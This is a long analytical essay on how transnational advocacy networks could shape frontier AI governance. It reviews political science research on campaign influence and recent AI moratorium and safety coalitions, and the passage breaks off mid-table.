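# How effective transnational civil society networks could be in shaping AI governance

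## What transnational advocacy networks are and whom they must influence on AI

Civil society consists of organised groups, independent of government and business, that act for what they see as the public interest, such as charities, trade unions, churches, scientific societies and campaign groups. A transnational advocacy network forms when groups and individuals in several countries share a cause, exchange information and press for change together. Such networks have campaigned against torture, landmines and large dams, and for the past decade or so some have campaigned on artificial intelligence (AI). They have no military force, and most have little money compared with the governments and companies they want to influence. Political scientists have studied for about thirty years how these networks sometimes succeed despite this.

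Price (2003), in *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics*, reviewed seven books from the early part of that effort. He adds to the definition that the groups must forgo armed violence, since terrorist organisations are also private and cross borders. He also borrows a distinction between networks, coordinated campaigns and mass movements from Sanjeev Khagram, James Riker and Kathryn Sikkink. A network in this narrow sense is informal contact across borders, such as physicists in Moscow and Boston writing to one another about nuclear tests. In a coordinated campaign, the members agree on tactics, so groups in ten capitals might make the same demand in the same week. A mass movement brings large numbers of people out in protest. A cause can achieve a lot without mass protest. Matthew Evangelista, a historian of the Soviet and American scientists who worked for arms control,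 credits their patient education of officials with preparing the peaceful end of the Cold War.

Those Soviet scientists all worked for the state, so they fit the definition badly. Theorists who follow the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci go further and deny that any civil society exists independently of state and corporate power. Price thinks the case studies do not support such a sweeping claim, and he seems right. But the doubt also applies to AI, where technology companies fund some of the groups working on it and employ some of the critics.

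### The boomerang pattern

The American political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink set out the field's standard theory in *Activists beyond Borders* (1998), which is best known for the boomerang pattern. A group presses its own government and meets repression or refusal. It then sends information to allies abroad, who may be other campaigners, sympathetic officials or the staff of an international organisation. Those allies persuade their own governments, or the organisation, to put pressure on the first government, which may give way if the outsiders control something it values (aid, trade, reputation).

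Sikkink (2005), in *Patterns of Dynamic Multilevel Governance and the Insider-Outsider Coalition*, traces the pattern in the case of Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator. Even after Chile returned to democracy, an amnesty law kept his victims out of court. Chilean activists copied a tactic from Argentine colleagues and took their case to Spain's National Audience Court, which could hear cases about international crimes committed abroad. An association of Spanish prosecutors and a left-wing party helped them. The Spanish case led to Pinochet's arrest in London in 1998, and Britain's Law Lords held that Britain could extradite him for torture because Chile, Spain and Britain had all ratified the Torture Convention. Britain eventually let him go home for reasons of health and politics. But while he was in detention, Chile's Supreme Court decided that past disappearances were continuing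 crimes and so fell outside the amnesty, and victims were able to reopen hundreds of cases.

Whether campaigners try a boomerang at all depends, for Sikkink, on how open institutions are to them at home and abroad:

| | International institutions closed | International institutions open |
|---|---|---|
| **Home institutions closed** | Little activism and poor odds (monetary policy) | Boomerang (the Pinochet case) |
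| **Home institutions open** | Defensive campaigns against moving power abroad (protests against the World Trade Organization) | Work mostly at home, with international pressure in reserve |

Openness to campaigners varies by issue and by country. Chile was a democracy in 1998 but was still closed on this question, and countries with independent central banks similarly close monetary policy to campaigners. Activists also create some of the openings they use. For example, nobody knew whether activists could use the Spanish court until Argentines and Chileans brought it a case.

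Keck and Sikkink sort the networks' methods into four tactics. The first is to get credible information quickly to people who can use it. Amnesty International, for example, documented people whom security forces had seized and then denied holding, and made "disappearances" a category of abuse when, as Price notes, the practice had no name. The second is to use symbols to make a distant situation vivid. In 1992, five hundred years after Columbus reached the Americas, Rigoberta Menchú, a Maya activist from Guatemala, won the Nobel Peace Prize, and Indigenous groups used the occasion to press their claims. The third is leverage, which means getting a more powerful actor to apply pressure, as when Latin American human rights activists urged other states to make economic aid depend on progress towards democracy. The fourth is to hold governments to their commitments. In 1975 the Soviet Union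 signed the Helsinki Final Act, which included human rights pledges, and the next year dissidents in Moscow set up a group to record the breaches.

The theory also separates five levels at which a network can have an effect: the international agenda, the positions that governments and organisations state, their procedures, their policy, and their behaviour. On AI, a network might get ministers to discuss loss of control at a summit, a government to declare it a serious risk, a UN body to let campaigners speak at its hearings, a parliament to pass a law on testing, and a company to hold back a model it would otherwise have released. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy* (Hall, Reiners and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which policy changed much more than behaviour. Many governments adopted national plans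 to carry out the UN Security Council's resolutions on women and armed conflict, but a large share of those plans had no budget.

### What has changed since the 1990s

That 2025 stocktaking describes campaigning as harder, though cheaper, than when Keck and Sikkink wrote. More than twenty permanent digital campaigning organisations, including MoveOn in the United States, GetUp in Australia and the international group Avaaz, have attracted over 18 million members, who join for free by filling in an online form. The organisations test messages on members, launch petitions quickly, and mostly mobilise members to pressure national politicians rather than international bodies. Sceptics call this "clicktivism", but Hall and colleagues point to research in which online action widened networks and helped them grow quickly. They treat it as a supplement to lobbying and street protest. Campaigners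 also use satellite images and drones to monitor deforestation and illegal fishing.

Private law firms have also begun doing unpaid human rights work alongside UN agencies, with resources few charities can match. Some human rights advocates have stopped lobbying diplomats and instead work quietly with the independent experts who interpret UN treaties, whom they often knew before the experts took office. That approach may suit a technical subject like AI better than a petition does, but only well-connected advocates can use it. As established charities have become more professional, they have come to spend more time on administration and tend to soften their demands.

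Opponents have learned the same methods. CitizenGo, a conservative organisation modelled on the progressive digital groups, has 18 million members and campaigns in over a dozen languages. Between 2008 and 2018 it spent $32.7 million on campaigns in Europe against what it calls gender ideology. Research on such contests suggests that advocates do worse when their opposition is stronger. On AI, the best-funded opposition to binding rules comes from companies.

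More than 130 countries have also stepped up repression of non-governmental organisations over three decades, mostly through legal and administrative means, such as limits on foreign funding, and less often through violence. This particularly damages the boomerang, because a local group that calls in foreign allies may lose more than it gains where the authorities treat foreign ties as disloyalty. These are also the places where home institutions are closed and a boomerang would be most useful.

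### Who decides about frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write, program and reason across most subjects, and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Only a few companies train them, because training one takes vast numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of money. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and those in China include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Governance here means any rule or promise that steers what these companies do.

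*Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) treats what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release it as the decisions that matter most. Private firms make many of these decisions, whereas the target in the standard boomerang pattern is a government. States keep power over markets, infrastructure, chips and the firms themselves, as Chesterman stresses, but very few states have much of it.

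The United States has the most power because it is home to most of the leading developers and its export controls on advanced chips restrict what companies elsewhere can train. How it uses this power changes with the administration. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended controls to the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of certain closed models. Its successor declined to enforce that rule and moved to rescind it, but kept controls on chips. In June 2026 the president issued an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026). The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).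 It was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was unknown which models the framework covers. He calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The administration prefers to speak of partnership. When the White House presented a "super intelligence" order and an industry accord in September, the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026).

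This is difficult for campaigners to target because the US government is now involved in release decisions through a document that outsiders cannot read. In Sikkink's terms, this part of the issue is nearly closed, although the country is open.

China has the other large cluster of developers. Since 2023 its internet regulator has required companies to register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. The state clearly has power over its firms, but its closed political system leaves foreign networks few independent partners. The European Union's influence comes mainly from its market, because companies that want European customers must comply with the EU AI Act of 2024. The Act bans some uses of AI and sets strict requirements for others that it classes as high-risk. But the EU can also be pushed to loosen its rules. According to *Advocating for AI Accountability and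 Governance*, a study by the worldwide civil society alliance CIVICUS, the European Commission has proposed delaying some provisions and weakening some safeguards under pressure from the technology industry and the Trump administration.

The loosest form of governance is a company's own commitment, such as a published policy on the dangers it will test for or limits on what customers may do. Such commitments can have consequences. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US Department of Defense not to use the company's Claude model for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance, and a public clash followed in early 2026. But a company can rewrite its own promises. National or EU law binds every company within its reach and can carry penalties. International agreements apply to states, which must then bind their companies, and nearly all such agreements on AI are voluntary.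 In the Global Digital Compact, adopted in 2024, UN members committed to keeping their digital legislation in line with international law but only asked companies to respect human rights. The UN estimated that year that only the seven rich democracies of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred states had joined none.

It is unclear whether weak agreements are worth a campaign's effort. Chesterman notes that human rights rules grew out of commitments that many states joined but that required little of them. Amnesty built later campaigns on principles in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and Price found other cases in which campaigners rallied around a weak text. The argument against such agreements is that states learn from unenforced treaties not to take international law seriously. Price also concedes that researchers had not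 compared these successes with the weak agreements that faded away, so the hopeful view rests on a selected sample. Even if that view is correct, this approach may be too slow for AI, because human rights norms took much of the twentieth century to emerge and AI companies release new models every few months.

This affects whom a boomerang campaign could pressure. An American campaigner whom the US government ignores can go to the EU, which may then put pressure on a company directly through its European sales. Pressuring the US government itself from outside is much harder, because no foreign government has the kind of hold over the United States or China that aid donors had over Latin American governments in the 1980s.

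The groups active on AI come from several traditions. European Digital Rights, Access Now, India's Internet Freedom Foundation and Brazil's Coalizão Direitos na Rede grew out of digital rights work and concentrate on issues like surveillance, discrimination and government use of AI. Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots coalition campaign on autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety, ControlAI and PauseAI focus mainly on catastrophic risks from frontier models. Open letters calling for a pause or a prohibition have come mostly from this safety camp. Research institutes such as the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and AI Now in New York supply analysis to campaigners and legislators.

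Some of these groups have cooperated on a large scale. CIVICUS describes a coalition of 150 organisations that worked on the EU AI Act, and a Brazilian campaign that pushed back a first, industry-friendly bill; a stricter bill has replaced it but is not yet law. But most of civil society is not involved. Only 17 per cent of the organisations that answered CIVICUS's survey try to influence how AI is developed, deployed or regulated. About a third would like to, and nearly half do no such work. The true share trying to influence AI may be lower, because organisations that answer a survey about AI probably care about it more than most. Respondents lack money and technical staff, and 45 per cent complained that those who deploy AI do not disclose when or how they use it. Travel costs and visa rules put the global AI summits and the UN's dialogue on AI governance largely out of reach for groups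 in poorer countries. Disha Verma of the Tech Global Institute told CIVICUS that funders in India and abroad readily pay for work on safety institutes and guardrails, but lose interest once a researcher suggests that policing or welfare might not need AI.

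## How a campaign's influence is measured

Governments that sign a treaty after years of campaigning may have wanted it anyway or changed their minds for some other reason, so the timing alone does not justify the credit that campaigners usually claim. In the 1990s, for example, left-of-centre parties came to power across the Western democracies at about the same time. Price asks how far that unusual period explains the decade's apparent campaign successes, such as the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and the International Criminal Court. The same doubt would arise if AI safety groups campaigned for pre-release testing for two years and a government required it a month after an AI-assisted attack on a power grid.

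Researchers look for counterfactual influence, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the campaign. A campaign that gets everything it asked for has no influence if the same result would have happened anyway, while a campaign that loses can still have a lot of influence. *NGO Influence in International Organizations* (Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues, 2015) points out that a non-governmental organisation (NGO) may shape a result by resisting its opponents, so a weak law can be a success for groups that prevented a weaker one. If a rule was coming anyway and a campaign brought it forward by three years, the campaign's effect is that the rule applied three years earlier.

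### Tracing decisions and comparing cases

Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without a campaign, so they have to infer it. One way is to use drafts, minutes and interviews to establish what officials intended before the campaigners reached them, what the campaigners told them, what the officials then did, and what else happened in between. *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations* (Betsill and Corell, 2001) proposes a test for such work: an NGO has influence when it deliberately passes on information and negotiators behave differently as a result. Evidence that NGOs attended the talks or were active there does not meet this test. A companion article, *A Comparative Look at NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations* (Corell and Betsill, 2001), applies the same questions to the negotiations on desertification and the Kyoto Protocol.

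Price thinks Evangelista's history of the Cold War scientists is the most convincing of the books he reviewed, because Evangelista tests his explanation against rivals. Soviet policy on nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces might have changed because the military wanted it to, because of American pressure, or because the economy was failing. Evangelista weighs each of these against the scientists' influence. He also looks for occasions when scientists told leaders the opposite of what they wanted to hear and still affected policy. These cases are good evidence of influence because politicians often use experts to justify what they have already decided, and they can't use unwelcome advice that way.

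Tracing a campaign's influence depends on people leaving records or being willing to talk. Hall and colleagues note that informal lobbying, such as the quiet work with UN treaty experts, is harder to study, so tracing probably underestimates its influence.

Researchers can also compare similar cases that had more and less campaigning. *Making Global Governance Accountable* (Lall, 2023) does this for three economic institutions. The World Bank faced a large campaign over a destructive dam project on India's Narmada River. Well-connected groups in Washington persuaded the United States, Japan and Western European governments to threaten the Bank's funding, and the Bank set up a panel to hear complaints from people its projects had harmed. Fewer NGOs work on finance, which one insider called "drier", and the International Monetary Fund has no such complaints procedure. Fewer still work on trade,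 and the World Trade Organization has neither a complaints procedure nor an evaluation office.

Campaigning may not fully explain why the World Bank opened up more than the World Trade Organization, because governments can also monitor the two institutions to different degrees. The World Trade Organization mostly hosts negotiations, which governments can watch for themselves, but they struggle to see what the World Bank does in distant villages. As Lall argues, they therefore had more to gain from opening up the Bank. He also describes a UN trade and development body that faced about as much pressure as other development institutions but reformed far less. Three or four cases are too few to separate the effect of a campaign from that of governments' own reasons for agreeing with it.

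### Statistical studies

With enough cases, researchers can try to separate the possible sources of influence statistically. Tallberg and colleagues drew a random sample of 900 NGOs active in five international bodies: the UN, its environment programme, the African Union, the Council of Europe and the Organization of American States. Between December 2011 and July 2012, 423 of them completed a questionnaire. Each NGO rated its own impact on policy from 1 to 10 and reported how much access it had, how often it supplied information, how many staff it employed and how often it tried to mobilise the public.

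Access was the most consistent predictor of how NGOs rated their own influence. Those with many opportunities to take part rated it higher than those with none, by about 1.6 points at the UN, 3.3 at the environment programme and 3.6 in the regional bodies. At the UN, NGOs that very commonly supplied expertise or reported the views of affected groups rated their influence about 2.3 points higher than those that supplied nothing. Neither staff numbers nor public mobilisation made a systematic difference. A French representative, one of 19 diplomats and UN officials interviewed, said that a loud message was useless if it could not fit into the diplomatic process.

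The NGOs rated their own influence, which is an obvious weakness. Tallberg and colleagues checked whether groups with a reason to exaggerate, such as those that depend on membership fees, rated themselves higher, and found that they did not. This makes it less likely that one type of NGO exaggerates more than another, but they could all be exaggerating. The same person also reported both access and influence, and an optimist might rate both highly, which could make the two look more closely related than they are.

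The result on public mobilisation is also easy to overinterpret. The study compares NGOs with one another inside the same institutions. If a mass campaign changed a whole institution's position, every sympathetic NGO there would benefit, including those that never organised a protest, and the comparison would miss the effect. A campaign aimed at a parliament may also work quite differently, because legislators, unlike UN officials, face elections.

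Lall avoids self-ratings by scoring 52 international institutions on five kinds of accountability, such as whether they publish documents and hear complaints. Each institution could score up to five points on each kind in every year from 1960 to 2018. He also counted the international NGOs working on each institution's subject. He compared each institution with itself over time to remove the effect of fixed differences between institutions, and he allowed for trends that affected all of them in the same year.

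An increase of about 50 per cent in the number of NGOs was associated with a rise of 0.33 points in the combined score. This is small on a 25-point scale, but institutions rarely change much in a year, and it is enough to move one from the median to the 84th percentile of yearly change. More than half of the association came from NGOs with headquarters in an institution's five largest member economies. Counting only NGOs from the three largest economies or fewer made the estimate much smaller, which suggests that campaigners need support from several powerful governments.

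NGOs might gather where reform is already under way, so Lall also predicted NGO numbers from things that recent reforms could not have caused, such as the worldwide spread of telephones combined with how fast the number of NGOs on each subject had grown before 1960. With these predictions, the estimated effects became larger. The effect disappeared when he gave each institution the NGO numbers of a random institution in another field. This is about the strongest evidence available in this field, but it concerns how institutions run themselves rather than what states or companies do, and the number of NGOs on a subject is only a rough measure of campaigning.

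Böhmelt and Betzold (2012), in *The impact of environmental interest groups in international negotiations*, studied environmental agreements from 1946 to 1998 and found that states made stronger commitments where more environmental groups took part and had more access. They do not claim causation, and they note that states often exclude NGOs when the bargain matters a lot to them. If so, part of the pattern could arise because governments admit campaigners when they have little to lose. AI negotiations between the United States and China would be an obvious case for excluding them.

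### The bias from studying successes

Most research on campaigns consists of case studies, and researchers mostly choose campaigns that achieved something. Price concedes that there is "some merit" to the complaint that the field neglects failures. This selection makes campaigns look more effective than they are. A reader who knows of ten famous victories and two defeats may think that campaigns usually win, even though hundreds of failures were never written about and many issues never became campaigns.

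Studying only successful campaigns also distorts beliefs about why campaigns succeed. Suppose 20 of 100 campaigns succeeded, and 18 of those 20 used vivid stories about victims. Someone who studied only those 20 would conclude that such stories are close to essential. But if 72 of the 80 failed campaigns also used them, the success rate was 20 per cent both with stories (18 of 90) and without them (2 of 10), so the stories made no difference.

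Price does not think the focus on successful campaigns discredits the research. Keck and Sikkink did examine some failures, and he thinks many scholars chose successes to answer sceptics who believed moral campaigning could not influence states at all. One good counterexample is enough to refute that belief, and critics can study the failures themselves. I think that is a fair reply to the sceptics, but it does not help someone who wants to know the odds before starting a campaign. Price also notes that the books he reviewed contain almost nothing on campaigns aimed at China, a gap that matters for AI.

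### Proposed conditions for success

The conditions scholars have proposed come largely from these case studies, so they are hypotheses with some support. Price groups the conditions by campaigner, target and issue.

Campaigners need authority, which they get from expertise, moral standing or a claim to represent the people affected. Expertise seems to count most before formal negotiations begin, while ideas are still circulating. Ann Marie Clark's study of Amnesty International found that governments increasingly excluded campaigners as talks reached their crucial phases. Experts also lose influence when others stop seeing them as objective.

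The most common finding about targets is that a campaign needs somebody in power who cares about the country's reputation. Susan Burgerman, who studied the peace agreements in El Salvador and Guatemala, adds that these people must be able to control the armed forces, and that a major power with overriding interests in the country can block progress. Campaigns do better where organised local groups supply information and keep up the pressure. Against companies, they do better when a damaged reputation would hurt sales. The political system also matters. Scientists had difficulty reaching leaders in the centralised Soviet state, but once they did, those leaders could act on the advice. A decentralised state gives campaigners more people to approach but has more trouble carrying out their proposals.

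The condition that leaders care about their reputation explains nothing if the only evidence that they care is that they gave in. Researchers would have to measure this concern before the campaign. Price says the field still needs to explain how leaders come to care.

Keck and Sikkink argue that campaigns work best across cultures when they concern bodily harm to vulnerable people or legal equality of opportunity. Price's review of cases including nuclear testing and landmines shows that campaigners sometimes succeed on national security too, where scholars long expected them to fail.

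In *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, the political scientist Keith Krause (2014) names four ingredients of effective security campaigns: high uncertainty about policy, the possibility of reframing the issue, significant resources and strategic partners. The obstacles he identifies are vague goals, a lack of engagement by states and "policy stovepipes", meaning departments that each handle part of a problem in isolation. He calls his assessment preliminary and considers it an open question whether such activism has made people tangibly safer.

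Krause's emphasis on resources seems to conflict with the finding by Tallberg and colleagues that staff numbers had no systematic effect on an NGO's influence. Both may be right, because a campaign needs money to exist, but thirty extra employees may not give one NGO more influence than another at the UN. Krause's other condition, policy uncertainty, is probably met for frontier AI. The American government has changed its approach several times since January 2025, and officials who have not settled on a policy are easier to persuade than officials defending one.

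### A formula for the effect of a campaign

Even if a campaign clearly caused a treaty, the treaty may cover little of the activity that worries people, or states may ignore it. A simple formula puts these points together:

**effect = change in the probability of a rule × share of the relevant activity it covers × compliance**

The change in probability measures the campaign's counterfactual influence. It is the chance that the rule is adopted with the campaign minus the chance without it. Compliance should count only conduct that the rule changes, so it should exclude companies that would have run the required tests anyway.

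The numbers below are invented. They compare two possible treaties on frontier AI. Many states would sign the first, but the United States and China would not. The second is much less likely but includes both countries.

| Invented numbers | Likely treaty without the US and China | Unlikely treaty with both |
|---|---|---|
| Chance without the campaign | 20% | 1% |
| Chance with the campaign | 60% | 5% |
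| Change in probability | 40 points | 4 points |
| Share of frontier AI development covered | 5% | 90% |
| Compliance | 90% | 60% |
| **Effect** | **1.8%** | **2.2%** |

The effect is the share of frontier AI development that, on average, would follow the rule because of the campaign. The campaign for the likely treaty adds ten times as much to the chance of a treaty as the campaign for the broader one, but its effect is slightly smaller. The order would reverse if the campaign for the broader treaty raised that treaty's chance to only 3 per cent, because its effect would then fall to 1.1 per cent. Nobody can estimate the chance of a treaty between rival powers to within two percentage points, so campaigners cannot use the formula to choose between the treaties. The formula does show how much the effect depends on whether campaigners can influence Washington and Beijing at all.

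It also treats all rules as equally strict. A text weak enough for both governments to sign might require little, in which case 90 per cent coverage would overstate its effect.

The biggest omission is a treaty's effect on those outside it. Price asks whether agreements without the great powers, such as the landmine ban, are "hollow victories", and the answer depends on whether outsiders change their conduct anyway. If the narrow treaty led developers outside it to follow the rule in 5 per cent of their work, its effect would roughly double, rising by 1.9 percentage points to 3.7 per cent, well above that of the broader treaty. Developers could also move their work out of the countries that signed, which would reduce the treaty's coverage below its original 5 per cent.

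## How an issue is taken up and a coalition formed

Most causes never become international campaigns. The political scientist Charli Carpenter argues that this is largely because they are turned down by gatekeepers, large and well-connected organisations whose adoption of an issue leads others to adopt it. In disarmament, she names the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (Carpenter, 2011) compares landmines and blinding lasers, which states had banned after campaigns, with depleted uranium and autonomous weapons, which campaigners had mostly left alone. She attributes much of the difference to decisions inside the best-connected organisations, rather than to states or the people who first raised each issue.

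Carpenter and her colleagues also held focus groups with people who work on human security (the protection of civilians from war and similar threats) and asked how leading organisations choose issues. *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014) sorts the answers into five categories: the issue's promoters, the adopting organisation, the political context, the nature of the issue, and relations within the network. When participants judged specific causes, they talked most consistently about the last two. For example, an organisation might turn down a good cause because a partner already works on it.

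She combined this with interviews and a map of which organisations belonged to which disarmament campaigns in 2012. The map distinguishes hubs, which have many direct ties to other organisations, from brokers, which may have fewer ties but connect groups that otherwise have no contact. News between those groups therefore tends to pass through the broker. From 2007 she also followed campaigners as they pitched three causes to the leading organisations: amends for civilians harmed in lawful attacks, a ban on infant male circumcision and a ban on autonomous weapons.

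One weakness of focus groups is that people asked to explain their own choices tend to give respectable reasons. This makes these professionals' mention of their relations with other organisations more telling.

### An adopted weapon and a neglected one

In 2004, academics began warning about fully autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without a human operator. Carpenter recalls on the politics blog Duck of Minerva that when she asked disarmament professionals about these weapons in 2009, one replied, "You don't need a norm for science fiction." In spring 2011 no NGO formally had the issue on its agenda. Late that year the president of the Red Cross raised it in a speech, and in 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban. Within a month, nine well-known organisations had joined a steering committee, and by mid-May 2013 the new campaign had 29 members.

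Depleted uranium, a dense by-product of nuclear enrichment, is used in shells that pierce tank armour. A coalition has lobbied for a ban since 2003, and by 2014 Iraq and a few other countries supported one. But as Carpenter wrote that year, also on Duck of Minerva, neither the Red Cross nor Human Rights Watch had made it a priority. One reason was that the issue spans health, the environment and arms control, and she has found that it is hard to get organisations to take up such issues. Another was that leading NGOs prefer causes with both personal testimony and statistics, and a clear link between the weapon and the harm. There was testimony about birth defects in Iraq, but researchers had done few large studies, and the coalition's own coordinator, Doug Weir, said the main question was how far civilians were exposed.

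A chemist replied beneath the post that depleted uranium is less dangerous than campaigners claim, which would make the gatekeepers' caution sensible. Carpenter answered that nobody would find the evidence until some organisation ran serious studies. Both points seem right, which leaves neglected causes needing money to produce the evidence that would attract it. But evidence can't fully explain which issues campaigners take up, because autonomous weapons had not yet harmed anyone when they took up that one. Public interest doesn't explain the choice either. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, Carpenter notes that the public had barely heard of autonomous weapons, while pilotless drones were a much better-known cause.

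The change between 2009 and 2012 is the best evidence for her theory. In 2012 autonomous weapons were still hypothetical and the academics were making much the same case, but two central organisations had taken up the issue. Her theory is less good at predicting when such organisations will do so. Her 2011 article used autonomous weapons as an example of a neglected issue, and the campaign began the next year.

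The campaign against depleted uranium also made some progress. Norway's government began funding the coalition in 2009. The money paid for research reports and for Weir to attend meetings on other weapons, where he made allies. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation and a broker on Carpenter's map, joined the steering committee and gave the coalition a base for research in Iraq. A neglected cause can therefore move towards the centre of a network through brokers, although this coalition had still not won over a hub after more than a decade.

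### Organisations or the people inside them

In *Targeting Lethal Weapons*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019) argue that Carpenter gives large organisations too much credit. They studied six campaigns, on landmines, cluster munitions, small arms, nuclear weapons, explosive weapons in towns and autonomous weapons, using interviews, campaigners' career histories and links between websites. They found that the same small group of professionals repeatedly held central roles while moving between employers. Someone who has learned UN procedure and weapons law on one campaign wants another that uses those skills, and can steer a new employer towards it.

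They use this to explain why the autonomous weapons campaign began when it did, even though there were no victims, no simple message and no state sponsor, and two other weapons campaigns were already competing for attention. In their account, campaigns start when experienced people have time and money to spare, and when organisations race to be first on a new issue. That race can produce what they call "campaign pathologies", campaigns launched without enough money or political support that then draw attention away from other causes.

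The two accounts agree that a fairly small circle decides which issues are taken up, and they are hard to tell apart in practice because the best-connected professionals often work for the best-connected organisations. Still, if Carpenter is right, an AI safety group should try to persuade the leadership of an organisation like Human Rights Watch. If Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen are right, it may do better to hire people who have run treaty campaigns, or to help them see AI as their next campaign.

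### How extreme risk reached the rights organisations

Frontier AI looks unpromising by Carpenter's criteria. It cuts across issues including labour, privacy, weapons and the environment, and the worst outcomes that safety groups fear have no victims who could testify. Rights organisations initially reacted much as the disarmament professionals had in 2009. Before Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the head of Amnesty International's algorithmic accountability work warned against letting "speculative discourses" about existential threats lead the event (*Artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms*, 2023). Other campaigners who attended asked for regulation of well-established harms, such as those from software that sets workers' pay or decides who gets benefits (AI Now Institute, *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*).

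By September 2025 AI safety had a well-known advocate from outside the field in Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate, who announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN, according to the French safety centre CeSIA (2025). In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly supported him, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026).

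Two days later Fight for the Future, an American digital rights group that had campaigned against AI surveillance, responded with its *Statement* (2026). In it, the group's director, Evan Greer, told people not to trust the industry's billionaires but to take them seriously when they call their own technology dangerous. This gave rights groups a way to take up the issue without endorsing the people who had promoted it.

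On 29 September, civil society organisations called for an immediate global moratorium on frontier AI, that is, a halt until stated conditions are met. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* puts the number of organisations and experts behind it above sixty. They include members of IFEX, an international network of free expression groups, one of which published the full text in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). The signatories describe their fields as digital and labour rights, corporate accountability, gender and racial justice, education, environmental justice and civil liberties. They want governments to stop the development, financing and sale of frontier models and start negotiating a binding agreement. They want companies to stop developing, deploying and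 selling the models, and investors to pause funding and press the companies they own to comply. The halt would last until five conditions hold:

- Independent assessors certify models before release against internationally agreed safety and human rights standards, and check that people can contain them and shut them down.
- Companies disclose what they spend on development and on safety, along with serious incidents, known risks and failed tests.
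- Companies must by law look for and address harms to people and the environment throughout their supply chains, with civil and criminal liability for executives as well as firms.
- Governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself or builds better successors) that outruns containment.
- Strict controls apply to AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

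This is close to an open-ended ban, because the halt could not end until many governments had negotiated international standards that do not exist yet. The signatories define frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models with "the potential to cause severe or widespread harm", which gives legislators no threshold to write into law. The conditions also show how a broad coalition accumulates demands. Rules for AI in hospitals may be worthwhile, but it is not obvious why training a frontier model should have to wait for them.

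The signatories mostly list present harms, such as fraud, surveillance and lost entry-level jobs. They give existential threat one sentence, which they attribute to experts. But their fourth condition is a demand that comes directly from the safety camp. The next day, the Business and Human Rights Centre published an opinion piece called *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*, a title few rights organisations would have used in 2023.

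In explaining this change, the signatories point to the developers, whose acceptance of a slowdown they call "a significant admission". Safety groups may have influenced the developers first, but the sequence of events fits persuasion by company executives at least as well as persuasion by fellow campaigners. Signing also takes little effort. In the autonomous weapons case, the Red Cross president gave a speech, Human Rights Watch commissioned and published research, and nine organisations took on running a campaign. A comparable commitment on frontier AI would be a large rights organisation assigning its own staff and budget to work on the moratorium.

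### The Pro-Human Declaration and Coalition

Safety groups had meanwhile built a different alliance. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, calls for humans to stay in charge of AI. Its endorsers include American unions (the American Federation of Teachers, the screen actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO federation), the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, Progressive Democrats of America and the consumer group Public Citizen. The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI also endorsed it. Few policies could attract both family-values conservatives and progressive Democrats, and that range helps with a divided Congress. But most of the forty or so organisations listed first on the Declaration are American, so it looks more like a domestic coalition than a transnational one.

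The Pro-Human AI Coalition that followed is more international. It reports more than 50 member organisations on four continents, including AI Safety Asia, the Atlantic Council and an Oxford University governance programme. Its members are mostly research and policy organisations, which lack the mass membership that unions and churches gave the Declaration. The coalition plans to coordinate policy work, test campaign messages, encourage demand for safer products, design alternative AI systems and help countries other than the United States and China work together.

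The same few institutions are behind much of this. The Future of Life Institute lists the Declaration among its projects on its website, which also carries *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a response to world leaders' calls to rein in the race to superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the institute, also co-founded the Coalition, and the institute sits on the Coalition's steering committee. So do the philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network and Project Liberty, which the American businessman Frank McCourt founded.

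Norway's grant to the uranium coalition shows how one committed funder can help a cause, but relying on a few funders has drawbacks. If one of them changes its priorities, several groups that look independent may shrink at the same time. Opponents can also describe a broad alliance as one donor's project. Funders also influence which demands groups have the staff to pursue, as Disha Verma complained to CIVICUS.

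### One network or several

*Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of fragmentation. It compares four letters that appeared between July and October 2026. The call for a moratorium was not one of them. Jason Pielemeier directs the Global Network Initiative, which brings together companies, rights groups and academics.

| Letter | Who organised it | Signatures |
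|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* (July) | Employees of frontier AI companies, with two nonprofits | 1,386 employees |
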